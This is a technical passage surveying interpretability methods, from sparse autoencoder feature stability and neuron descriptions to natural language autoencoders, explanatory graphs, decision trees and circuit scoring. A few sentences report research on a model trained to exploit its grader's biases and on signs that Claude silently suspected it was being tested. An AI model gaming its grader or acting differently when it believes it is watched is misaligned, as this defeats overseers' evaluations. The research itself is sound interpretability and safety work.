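Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would list the features a network really has. If so, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should produce much the same list. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both autoencoders had 32,768 features and received the same text in the same order. They differed only in the random numbers they started from, which were set by a "seed".

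The order of the features is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs features across the two dictionaries to maximise their average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 for each. By this test, 42 per cent of features were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the others. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30 per cent of them.

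Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well the label picked out texts that activate the feature. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder might never have found the citation feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

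The problem is partly due to the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty shared more of their features than TopK autoencoders did, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller ReLU dictionaries had reported that over 90 per cent of features were shared. But larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features, which makes it harder to list every feature.

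Gerasimov and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, and counted how often a feature from one run reappeared in the others. The average was about 75 per cent. This isn't directly comparable with the 42 per cent, since the model and dictionary size were different and they compared only decoder directions. The average also combines many features that reappeared in nearly every run with a smaller group that reappeared in almost none.

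GPT-2's predictions depended much more on the stable features than on the unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of the stable features from the rebuilt activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next word. They then removed four times as many unstable features, to roughly make up for their being active less often, and the predictions worsened much less. Descriptions of unstable features also mentioned substrings (fragments of words) more often, in 39 per cent of cases compared with 11 per cent for stable ones.

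They also found that the unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space. This can happen when a region has no natural directions. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees describe them as well as three at 60, 180 and 300. The nearest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none would count as shared, although both sets cover the same plane. In such a case the plane may be a real property of the network's activations, but the individual features, and any labels on them, are products of the particular run.

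Even if autoencoders from different runs found the same features, those features could reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the features were about as easy to label, according to automatic scores, as those from trained models, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations about as well.

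A random network still receives real words and passes on some trace of them, so it could have a feature for a particular word without any training. Labels for more abstract features would be harder to explain this way, and Heap and colleagues call for measures of abstractness as well as routine comparisons with random networks. Their result is a serious objection to treating a high average labelling score as evidence that an autoencoder has uncovered what a network learned. It is a weaker objection to Gerasimov and colleagues' removal experiment, which measured the effect on GPT-2's predictions.

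A feature's number, like a unit's, identifies it only within one training run. A second run may also spread the same information over different features. Before relying on a label, users can train a second autoencoder as a precaution, which takes little compute compared with training a second language model.

### Several roles for one neuron

Keeping the neuron and describing its roles separately avoids the need for a dictionary. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models. GPT-4o receives texts that strongly activate a neuron, writes a broad description, and splits it into single conditions, such as "activates when the symbol # starts a comment". A program groups conditions with similar meanings and picks one from each group as a separate meaning of the neuron. GPT-4o then rewrites each chosen condition for up to five rounds, producing eight candidates per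 round, and keeps the candidate with the best score.

The score is the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those that another model predicts from the description. Liu and colleagues tested the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings on average, depending on the layer, while those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B had between 2.2 and 2.5. Final scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, about 0.05 to 0.10 higher than without the rewriting.

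The only scored baseline is the same procedure without rewriting. Some improvement over it was to be expected, because the rewriting selects descriptions by the same kind of score. The comparison with an earlier method, which gives one description per neuron, consists only of examples for the reader to judge. The results are therefore evidence that rewriting helps, but not that several descriptions predict a neuron better than one.

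The count of meanings is also doubtful, because the program groups sentences rather than activations. NeuronScope gives one Llama neuron three meanings: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. These look like one concept described at three levels of detail. A neuron that responded to both town names and cake recipes would be better evidence of polysemanticity.

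*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits up a neuron's weights instead of its description. A language model ends with a matrix $U$ that turns its internal numbers into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Multiplying a neuron's weights $w$ by $U$ shows which tokens' scores they raise most. Neurons that earlier researchers had tied to a single concept tend to raise the scores of a few related tokens strongly and have little effect on the rest.

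*Kurtosis* measures how far a set of scores is dominated by a few extreme values:

$$\text{Kurt}(z)=\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]-3$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. If one token out of ten scores 10 and the others 0, the kurtosis is 5.1. If five score 1 and five score −1, it is −2. The method, called ROTATE, turns the weights $w$ into a new direction $v$ that minimises

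$$\mathcal L=-\lambda\log\big(1+\text{Kurt}(vU)\big)+1-\cos(v,w)$$

The first term rewards a direction that favours a few tokens, and the cosine keeps that direction close to the neuron's weights. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting direction a *vocabulary channel*. The program then hides the tokens responsible for the high kurtosis and searches again, 50 times per set of weights.

In Gemma-2-2B, neuron 9005 of layer 18 outputs positive numbers on code and formal text about negation, and negative numbers on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". Its incoming weights have one channel for "negative" and another for "until", so the two kinds of text activate it for different reasons. A single label would have to describe only one kind or join the two with an "or".

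The search for channels uses no text, but a language model then describes each channel from its top tokens and the texts that match it best. Avrahamy and colleagues tested these descriptions for *faithfulness* and *completeness* on 100 random neurons per layer. To test faithfulness, they had a language model write texts that fitted a description and others that didn't. The channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more. To test completeness, they showed a judge a text that activated the neuron, and the judge had to pick the matching channel's description from five, four of which belonged to other neurons.

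| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | Best autoencoder baseline | Random | Completeness: ROTATE | Best autoencoder baseline | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

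ROTATE did best throughout, but the comparison favours it because the baseline uses an autoencoder for a task it was not designed for. The autoencoder is trained on the whole layer, and the baseline picks the features most similar to the neuron's weights. In Gemma, more than half of ROTATE's channels failed the faithfulness test.

A program that searches for directions with a few strong tokens might find them whether or not the neuron has any such role. In Gemma, the typical top token of a channel ranked about 122,000th out of 256,000 when tokens were ranked directly from the neuron's weights, roughly where a random token would fall. Avrahamy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that channels reveal tokens hidden from a direct reading of the weights. It could also mean that the search has moved far from the neuron's weights, so the behavioural tests are essential.

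Some of the other evidence favours ROTATE. Four runs from different random starts gave nearly the same channels, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched pairs. In a separate model, OLMo-2, the kurtosis of neurons' weights was close to zero before training and rose sharply early in training, so kurtosis does distinguish a trained network from a random one. Removing a channel from a neuron's incoming weights also brought the neuron's activation close to zero on inputs that matched that channel and barely changed it on the rest. Each input is matched to the channel it aligns with most, so some difference between the two groups was inevitable, but this matching did not guarantee a drop almost to zero.

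Combining the channels into one description per neuron helped most with weaker activations. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by how strongly they activated a neuron, a judge preferred ROTATE's descriptions in 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons with a method that relies on the strongest examples. ROTATE can only find roles that show up in the vocabulary, so it would miss a neuron that tracks a word's position in the text. Image classifiers have no such vocabulary, so the method doesn't work on them without changes.

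### Putting a momentary state into words

A unit, a feature or a channel stays the same from one input to the next, so a label for it can be right or wrong in general. A *natural language autoencoder* instead describes the activations of one layer at one token of one text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

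The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives the activations $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $d$ of a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to produce the original activations. Its output $R(d)$ determines the verbaliser's reward:

$$r(h,d)=-\lVert h-R(d)\rVert^2$$

Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser to write descriptions that earn a high reward, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to make better guesses from them. The description serves the same purpose as the list $z$ in a sparse autoencoder, but it is already in English, so nobody has to label it afterwards.

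The reward doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some runs degenerated into garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activations and 1 is perfect. The initial training on summaries typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training reached 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the two copies were probably not relying on a secret code.

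The descriptions contain many false statements about the text, and the rate hardly changed during training. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and then checking them by other means. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples whose questions had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language.

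AI agents also investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained, for an earlier study, to exploit known biases in the system that graded its answers. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause of its behavior without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected those habits.

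Šekrst and Geld object that the reward tests whether a description identifies a state, not whether it explains what the state does. Their example is a description that combines a list of apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry", with a claim that the model is choosing to put bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list. If so, deleting the claim, or replacing it with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would barely change the score.

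Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that true statements matter to the score. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the trend was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that these claims were all about the text, not about what the model was doing with it. False claims on a related subject also helped more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reconstructor relies on closeness of subject rather than truth.

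A better defence is that editing a description can change the model's behaviour. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded Claude Opus 4.6 for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows the state affects the choice, but they doubt that it shows the state is a belief about rewards, since changing a representation of the instructions might have the same effect.

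The objection matters most when the descriptions can't be checked against anything else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested without saying so. They found such signs in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 4 per cent of a sample of ordinary coding sessions. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the percentage. These results are decent evidence that something in the model differs between tests and ordinary use. But a state that responded only to the prompts' artificial style would produce the same results, and nobody can observe the suspicion directly to tell the two apart.

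Šekrst and Geld suggest keeping the method but separately listing the claims about what a state does and testing a sample of them. A researcher can test a claim by editing it and passing both versions of the description through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If the reconstruction changes, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations and see whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts. But a negative result would be hard to interpret. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to make Claude end a rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", the edit worked only about half the time, even though the original description was probably right.

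## Graphs and trees extracted from a trained network

If every unit in a horse classifier had a correct label, a reader would know that one filter responds to ears and another to faces, but not whether the two work together or how much each adds to the score for "horse". The logic and attributes branches of Liu and Xu's semantic class represent such relations as decision trees and graphs.

### Explanatory graphs

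A horse's head and neck can both activate the same filter, and a fence behind the horse may activate it too, giving its feature map three peaks. Network Dissection would give this filter one label. In *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) instead separate the peaks into several *part patterns*. They assume that around a peak from a real part of the animal, other filters respond to neighbouring parts at about the same distance and in the same direction in every photograph. They discard the fence because background peaks have no such regular neighbours.

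Each node in the graph represents one part pattern of one filter, and each layer of the graph corresponds to a layer of the network. An edge joins a node to one in the layer above that tends to be active at the same time, and the graph stores the usual displacement between them. For VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues used four layers of 512 filters, with 20 or 40 nodes per filter, for a total of 61,440 nodes. Each node below the top layer has 15 edges to the layer above.

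The program learns one layer at a time, from the top down. For layer $L$, it looks for the node positions and edges $\theta_L$ that make the layer's feature maps $X_L^I$ as probable as possible across all training images $I$, given the positions $R_{L+1}^I$ that it has already found for the nodes in the layer above:

$$\hat\theta_L=\arg\max_{\theta_L}\prod_I P\big(X_L^I\mid R_{L+1}^I,\theta_L\big)$$

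To give a feature map a probability, the program treats it as a scatter of points, so that an activation of 3 counts as three points at the same position. Any of the filter's $N$ nodes could have produced a point at position $p$, and so could a noise component:

$$P(p)=\frac{1}{N+1}\Big[\sum_{V=1}^{N}P(p\mid V)+P(p\mid\text{noise})\Big]$$

The noise component has the same low value everywhere. For a node $V$ with one edge, to a node $V'$ in the layer above, $P(p\mid V)$ is a bell curve centred on the place where $V'$ predicts that $V$ will be:

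$$P(p\mid V)=\mathcal N\big(p;\;p_{V'}+\mu_V-\mu_{V'},\;\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $p_{V'}$ is the position of $V'$ in this image, and $\mu_V$ and $\mu_{V'}$ are the two nodes' usual positions. With 15 edges, the centre is a weighted average of 15 predictions.

Take a node for a horse's ear, with an edge to a node for its face. Suppose that the face is usually at (100, 120), in pixels from the top left corner, and the ear at (80, 60), so the ear is 20 pixels to the left of the face and 60 above it. In a new photograph, the program has found the face at (150, 130), so it expects the ear at (130, 70). The ear node's filter has a peak of 2 at (128, 73), and a peak of 5 on the neck at (160, 110). The score for each peak is its activation multiplied by the height of the bell curve. If $\sigma$ is 10 pixels and the curve's highest point counts as 1, the scores are

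$$2\times0.94\approx1.9\qquad\text{and}\qquad5\times0.000004=0.00002$$

The ear node therefore goes to the weaker peak. Another node of the same filter can account for the neck, and the noise component for the fence.

The program has to learn the usual positions and the edges, which it does by *expectation-maximisation*:

1. Give every node a random usual position.
2. For each activation, estimate how likely it is that each node, or noise, produced it.
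3. Move each node's usual position to fit the activations it probably produced, and choose the 15 nodes in the layer above that best predict where they fall.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 20 rounds, then start on the next layer down.

The top layer has nothing above it, so each of its nodes has a fixed usual position in the image. This presumably works because Zhang and colleagues cropped every photograph to the animal. The method doesn't need people to label parts such as ears or faces, and learning the graph doesn't change the network. But Zhang and colleagues first retrained VGG-16 to separate one kind of animal from background images, so each graph describes a specialised network, not the original 1,000-class classifier.

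### How good the nodes are

Human raters looked at each node's highest-scoring matches and counted how many showed the same part. The nodes were more consistent than raw filters. Some of this advantage may come from selection, because for a layer with 512 filters, the comparison used only the 512 highest-scoring nodes but all 512 filters.

Zhang and colleagues also measured *location instability*, which is how much the distances from a node's position to a bird's head, back and tail vary between photographs. They expressed each distance as a share of the image's diagonal. The variation should be small if a node always marks the same part.

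| Network | Raw filters | Graph nodes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.133 | 0.085 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.135 | 0.086 |
| VGG-16 | 0.140 | 0.064 |
| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.194 | 0.107 |

On a 224-by-224-pixel image, the VGG-16 figures correspond to about 44 pixels for filters and 20 for nodes. The measure favors the graph because the learning procedure rewards nodes for keeping stable distances from one another.

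Locating named parts is a more independent test. Zhang and colleagues marked the head in three photographs of each kind of animal, picked out the nodes that fell near it, and used those nodes to find the head in new photographs. On birds, the average normalised error was 0.086 of the image's size, compared with 0.233 for the best conventional method. A related method that used part annotations to choose its patterns scored 0.092, so choosing patterns without annotations did not increase the error. For cows, however, the graph's error was 0.258, higher than the best competing method's 0.220.

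*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a longer account of the work, adds a stricter test, in which a predicted box must have an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one. The graph succeeded 39 per cent of the time on 30 kinds of animal from ImageNet, against 32 per cent for the best rival, and 20 per cent of the time on six kinds from another dataset, against 16. The graph finds the centre of a part without modelling its size, which probably explains much of the difference between the results of this test and the earlier one.

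These results are good evidence that the nodes contain usable information about where parts are, but much weaker evidence about how the network classifies horses. The program learns the edges from activations alone, without using the weights between the layers, so an edge from ear to face shows only that the two patterns occur together in a regular arrangement. The network might classify the horse just as well with the ear on the wrong side of the face. Moving the ear in a photograph and measuring the change in the horse score would test this.

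The graph also leaves things out. Zhang and colleagues describe it as "just a rough representation" of the network's knowledge and say that it still has trouble separating texture patterns. In one demonstration, they reconstructed an image using only the activations that the top 10 per cent of nodes had picked out. The animal remained but most of the background disappeared, which would be a serious omission if the classifier relied on grass to recognise horses.

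### Decision trees for convolutional networks

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, deal with the question that explanatory graphs leave open, which is how much each part contributes to the answer. In VGG-16, several layers of neurons lie between the last convolutional layer and the class scores, and ReLU sets some of these neurons to zero for any given photograph. Once it is clear which ones are zero, only multiplication and addition remain, so the score $y$ is approximately

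$$y\approx\sum_d g_d x_d+b$$

where $x_d$ summarises the activation of filter $d$, and $g_d$ is the rate at which the score rises with it. The filter's contribution is $g_d x_d$. The formula is only approximate because it reduces each feature map to a single number.

In the beach-and-street classifier, the eight averages go straight to the outputs, so $g$ would be the same for every photograph. In VGG-16, different photographs leave different neurons at zero, so $g$ varies. Suppose that a bird classifier has filters for heads, wings and feet, and that three photographs give these values:

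| Photograph | Head | Wing | Feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow on a branch | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Gull on a wall | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Gull in flight | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The cosine between the first two rows is 0.98, and neither has a cosine above 0.4 with the third. So it makes sense to group the standing birds into one *decision mode*, which relies mainly on heads and feet, and to put the flying bird in another.

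The program starts with one leaf for each photograph of the category and repeatedly merges two modes into a broader one. Each new mode gets a shared direction and a selection of the filters that matter most. The program chooses merges to increase

$$\log E=\sum_i\log\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}-\beta\,|V|$$

where $P(x_i)$ is the probability that the current tree gives to photograph $i$ as a member of the category, $Q(x_i)$ is the same for the starting tree, and $|V|$ is the number of modes at the top level. The formula rewards a short list of modes as long as they still separate birds from other images. Merging stops when it no longer helps.

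For a new photograph, the program first computes $g$ from the network. At each level of the tree, it then moves to the mode that most resembles $g$, rather than following the answer to a yes-or-no question as in an ordinary decision tree. Zhang and Zhu point out that the tree is for explaining the network's predictions, not for classification.

The method needs filters that each respond to one part. Zhang and colleagues replaced the top convolutional layer with a modified version, added another above it, and retrained the networks with a *filter loss* that pushes each filter towards a single part. A person then matched the filters to part names. Zhang and colleagues say that other ways of finding interpretable features would work in theory, but every network in their experiments had this modification. It isn't compatible with the shortcut connections in ResNet. The method therefore goes beyond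 post-design labelling, because the tree explains a network that was already modified to be easier to explain.

The results for VGG-16 on 30 kinds of ImageNet animal show what a reader loses by looking only at the broad modes:

| Level of the tree | Average number of modes | Error in the predicted score | Fit of the filter contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.8 | 0.052 | 0.23 |
| 10th | 69.1 | 0.063 | 0.36 |
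| 50th | 236.5 | 0.049 | 0.52 |
| 100th | 402.1 | 0.034 | 0.65 |

The fit compares each filter's estimated contribution with its actual contribution for that photograph, dividing the smaller by the larger. A fit of 0.23 means that a typical estimate is several times too large or too small, even though the predicted score is off by only about 5 per cent of its range. Other networks did better, but none had a fit above 0.47 at the second level. The few modes that a person could read in one sitting therefore predict the score fairly well but estimate the filters' contributions to it rather badly.

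Adding up the filters for each body part gives better figures. Zhang and colleagues compared each part's estimated contribution with the effect of removing that part's activations, and on birds the average error was about 1 per cent of the score. However, their published formula averages signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

### Soft decision trees

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) train a separate tree (a *surrogate*) to imitate the network's outputs, rather than trying to explain its hidden units. Their main test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

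Each inner node of the tree has one filter $w$ the size of the whole image and a bias $b$, and sends an image $x$ to the right with probability

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the choice more decisive. This is why the tree is "soft". Each leaf has a fixed list of probabilities for the ten digits, and the prediction comes from the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. A tree of depth 8 can have 256 leaves, but any one prediction involves only eight filters. One node in a smaller tree separates 3s from 8s, with a filter that looks for the two strokes that would close a 3 into an 8.

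During training, the tree's targets combine the correct answers with the network's probabilities. If the network gives a sloppy 3 a probability of 0.8 for "3" and 0.2 for "8", the tree learns that the digit looks somewhat like an 8, which the correct answer alone wouldn't show.

A depth-8 tree trained only on the correct answers classified 94.45 per cent of new digits correctly. The same tree trained with the network's help reached 96.76 per cent, and the network itself reached 99.21. Frosst and Hinton don't report *agreement*, the share of images on which the tree and the network give the same answer, but these accuracies mean it must lie between 95.97 and 97.55 per cent. Out of 10,000 test images, the tree trained with the network's help got 324 wrong and the network got 79 wrong. The two would disagree on 245 images if the tree repeated all of the network's mistakes, and on 403 if they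 never made a mistake on the same image.

On a harder dataset of capital letters, the distilled tree scored 81.0 per cent and its teacher, a group of networks, scored 95.9 per cent, so the two agreed on at most 85.1 per cent of the letters. For at least one letter in seven, the tree's path would explain an answer that the networks didn't give.

Even perfect agreement on outputs would not show that the two models take the same steps. Suppose that a network calls a photograph a beach when

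$$\text{sand}+\text{water}-1.5>0$$

and a tree first tests whether sand exceeds 0.5 and then, only if it does, whether water exceeds 0.5. If both features are always 0 or 1, the two models agree on every photograph. But the tree ignores water when there is no sand, while the network always adds the two together. The difference appears once a photograph has a sand value of 2 and no water. The network calls it a beach, and the tree doesn't.

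Frosst and Hinton write that the tree imitates the network but "works in a completely different way", and they propose using the tree in place of the network. The path through the tree is then a faithful explanation of the tree's own prediction, though the tree is less accurate than the network. If someone keeps using the network and shows people the tree, the path doesn't explain how the network reached its prediction.

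*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes an algorithm that builds a decision tree from the network's internal structure as well as its outputs. It uses the internal structure mainly for speed, because learning a decision tree from scratch can be extremely slow. A tree built this way is also more likely to match the network's steps, if the network represents the intermediate results along the tree's paths.

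### Graphs of concepts and features

Later work on image classifiers uses concepts as nodes and estimates how much one affects another. The *Visual Concept Connectome* (Matthew Kowal and colleagues, 2024) groups similar activations into concepts at several layers and draws edges between them. It weights each edge by how often a small step towards the earlier concept moves the network's activations towards the later one, a measure adapted from Been Kim and colleagues' test for concept vectors. Unlike the edges in an explanatory graph, these are meant to represent influence within the network, although only for small changes.

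Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, from March 2025, introduced *attribution graphs* for language models. The method starts with a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's layers of neurons using features that people can read more easily. Replacing those layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. According to rakaar, in *Paper of the Day*, the researchers then hold the model's attention patterns and normalisation fixed at their values for one prompt, which makes the features' effects on one another linear. An edge can then measure how much one feature contributes to another, much as $g_d x_d$ measures how much a filter contributes to a class score.

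A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It found that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages (Willison, 2025, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*).

Like a soft decision tree, the replacement model is a surrogate, but it has to imitate the outputs of inner layers as well as the final answer. It could still reach those outputs by different steps from the original model. Each graph covers one prompt, so supporting a general claim about the model requires many graphs or a separate experiment.

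### When a worse circuit gets a better score

Researchers often have several candidate graphs for the same behaviour and need a score to choose between them. In language models, the candidates are usually *circuits*, meaning subsets of a model's components and connections that supposedly perform a task. The usual test replaces every signal from outside the circuit with activations from another prompt, average activations or zeros, and checks whether the model's outputs stay the same.

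In October 2026 Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, reported that this test can prefer the worse of two circuits. Their main score, which they call faithfulness, is

$$F(S)=-\mathbb E_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the circuit's output probabilities $p_S$ are from the intact model's $p_M$. A perfect score is 0. On separate prompts, they also measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, except on one task, where they counted valid answers. A *misranking* is a pair of circuits of equal size in which the one with the better faithfulness score does worse on this second measure.

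They ran four automatic methods for finding circuits on four tasks, such as predicting which name completes a sentence. When the replacements came from other prompts, faithfulness misranked between 13.2 and 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. In those pairs, the circuit ranked higher was usually only slightly worse, by one or two percentage points on average. Each measurement used 100 prompts, so some of the misrankings may be due to chance.

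Others may occur because the two measures assess different things. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives 0.95 and 0.05. The first is much closer to the model's probabilities, but only the second gives the same answer as the model. The first would score higher on faithfulness, and it is hard to say that this ranking is wrong.

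This can't explain the effect of changing the replacements. One experiment tested edited versions of published circuits on completing a range of years with a later year than the first. Faithfulness misranked 4.4 per cent of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts and 53.4 per cent when they were zeros, although the circuits and the second measure were the same. With zeros, the circuit ranked higher in a misranked pair was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average. Geng and colleagues think the replacements give the remaining components inputs they would never normally receive, so the score partly depends on how well a circuit handles such inputs.

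To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, the other circuit then ranked higher on faithfulness, and the same restoration also worked on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of connections was enough. This supports their explanation, but the program could try up to 50 restorations per pair, and the restored signals may have supplied information that the circuit couldn't compute itself.

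"Worse" also has a limited meaning here because, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. Their second measure also replaces outside signals with activations from other prompts, so it is still subject to the distortion they describe. The experiments used small models and didn't include attribution graphs or explanatory graphs. Still, anyone who picks a circuit by its faithfulness score should check whether the ranking holds under a different kind of replacement, especially if the score came from replacing signals with zeros.

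## Testing whether a label is right

The label "detects dogs" can make four different claims about a unit, and each needs its own test:

- *The unit fires when there is a dog.* Collect images of dogs and count how many activate the unit.
- *The unit stays silent when there is no dog.* Collect the images that activate the unit and count how many have no dog in them.
- *Images made from the label activate the unit.* Have an image generator draw dogs, and run the pictures through the network.
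- *The network uses the unit to recognise dogs.* Switch the unit off, or change its activation, and see whether the network gets worse at dogs in particular.

A unit "fires" if its activation exceeds a threshold the researcher chooses. For a unit labelled "dog", comparing the label with the unit's exemplars only tests whether the unit fires on inputs without a dog, and only for its strongest activations.

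### Animal, dog or poodle

Suppose 1,000 images in a collection of 10,000 show animals, and 100 of those show dogs. A unit fires on 100 images: 80 of dogs, 15 of other animals and 5 with no animal. The label "animal" fits 95 per cent of these images, while "dog" fits only 80 per cent. But the unit fires on 80 per cent of all the dog images and only 9.5 per cent of all the animal images.

Recall is again the share of firings that the label fits, and precision is the share of matching images on which the unit fires. For an example of a label that is too narrow, suppose also that 20 of the dogs are poodles and the unit fires on 18 of them.

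| Score | "Animal" | "Dog" | "Poodle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| IoU | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Correlation, all images | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Correlation, half firings and half random images | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

"Dog" is the best label by F1, IoU and ordinary correlation, "animal" by recall, and "poodle" by precision. The table omits plain accuracy because it is almost useless for a unit that rarely fires. If the collection has no walruses, the label "walrus" is correct on the 9,900 images where the unit doesn't fire, so its accuracy is 99 per cent, compared with 90.9 per cent for "animal".

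The last row shows how much the choice of images matters. The 905 animals that don't activate the unit make up 9 per cent of the collection, but less than 5 per cent of a sample in which half the images activate it. The 20 firings that "dog" fails to predict rise from 0.2 per cent of the images to about 10 per cent. "Animal" therefore scores slightly higher than "dog", although most animals don't activate the unit.

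A test with generated images would probably favour "poodle", since the unit fires on nine poodles out of ten. The result for "animal" would depend on which animals the generator happened to draw. None of these scores shows whether the network uses the unit to recognise dogs.

### Which scores pass basic checks

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* applies two checks to 18 scores, most of them from earlier work. One check takes a correct label and removes the concept from a random half of the inputs that have it, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The other adds the concept to random inputs until about twice as many have it, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sensible score should fall in both checks. The table gives the share of units for which the score fell, averaged over several vision and language models.

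| Score | Concept removed from half | Concept added to as many again |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

The mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on the rest. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90 per cent of units in both checks, and also in a version with simulated units that matched their concepts perfectly. Only F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. Most failures came from rare concepts. In the simulations, every score except recall fell when labels were added, as long as the unit fired on more than 10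 per cent of inputs. Features from sparse autoencoders usually fire far less often than that, so the choice of score matters especially for them.

Another experiment used units whose correct labels are already known, such as the output neurons of a classifier. It measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation had the highest result, 0.88. F1 and IoU both reached 0.81, recall reached 0.67, and correlation computed on half top-activating and half random inputs reached 0.66.

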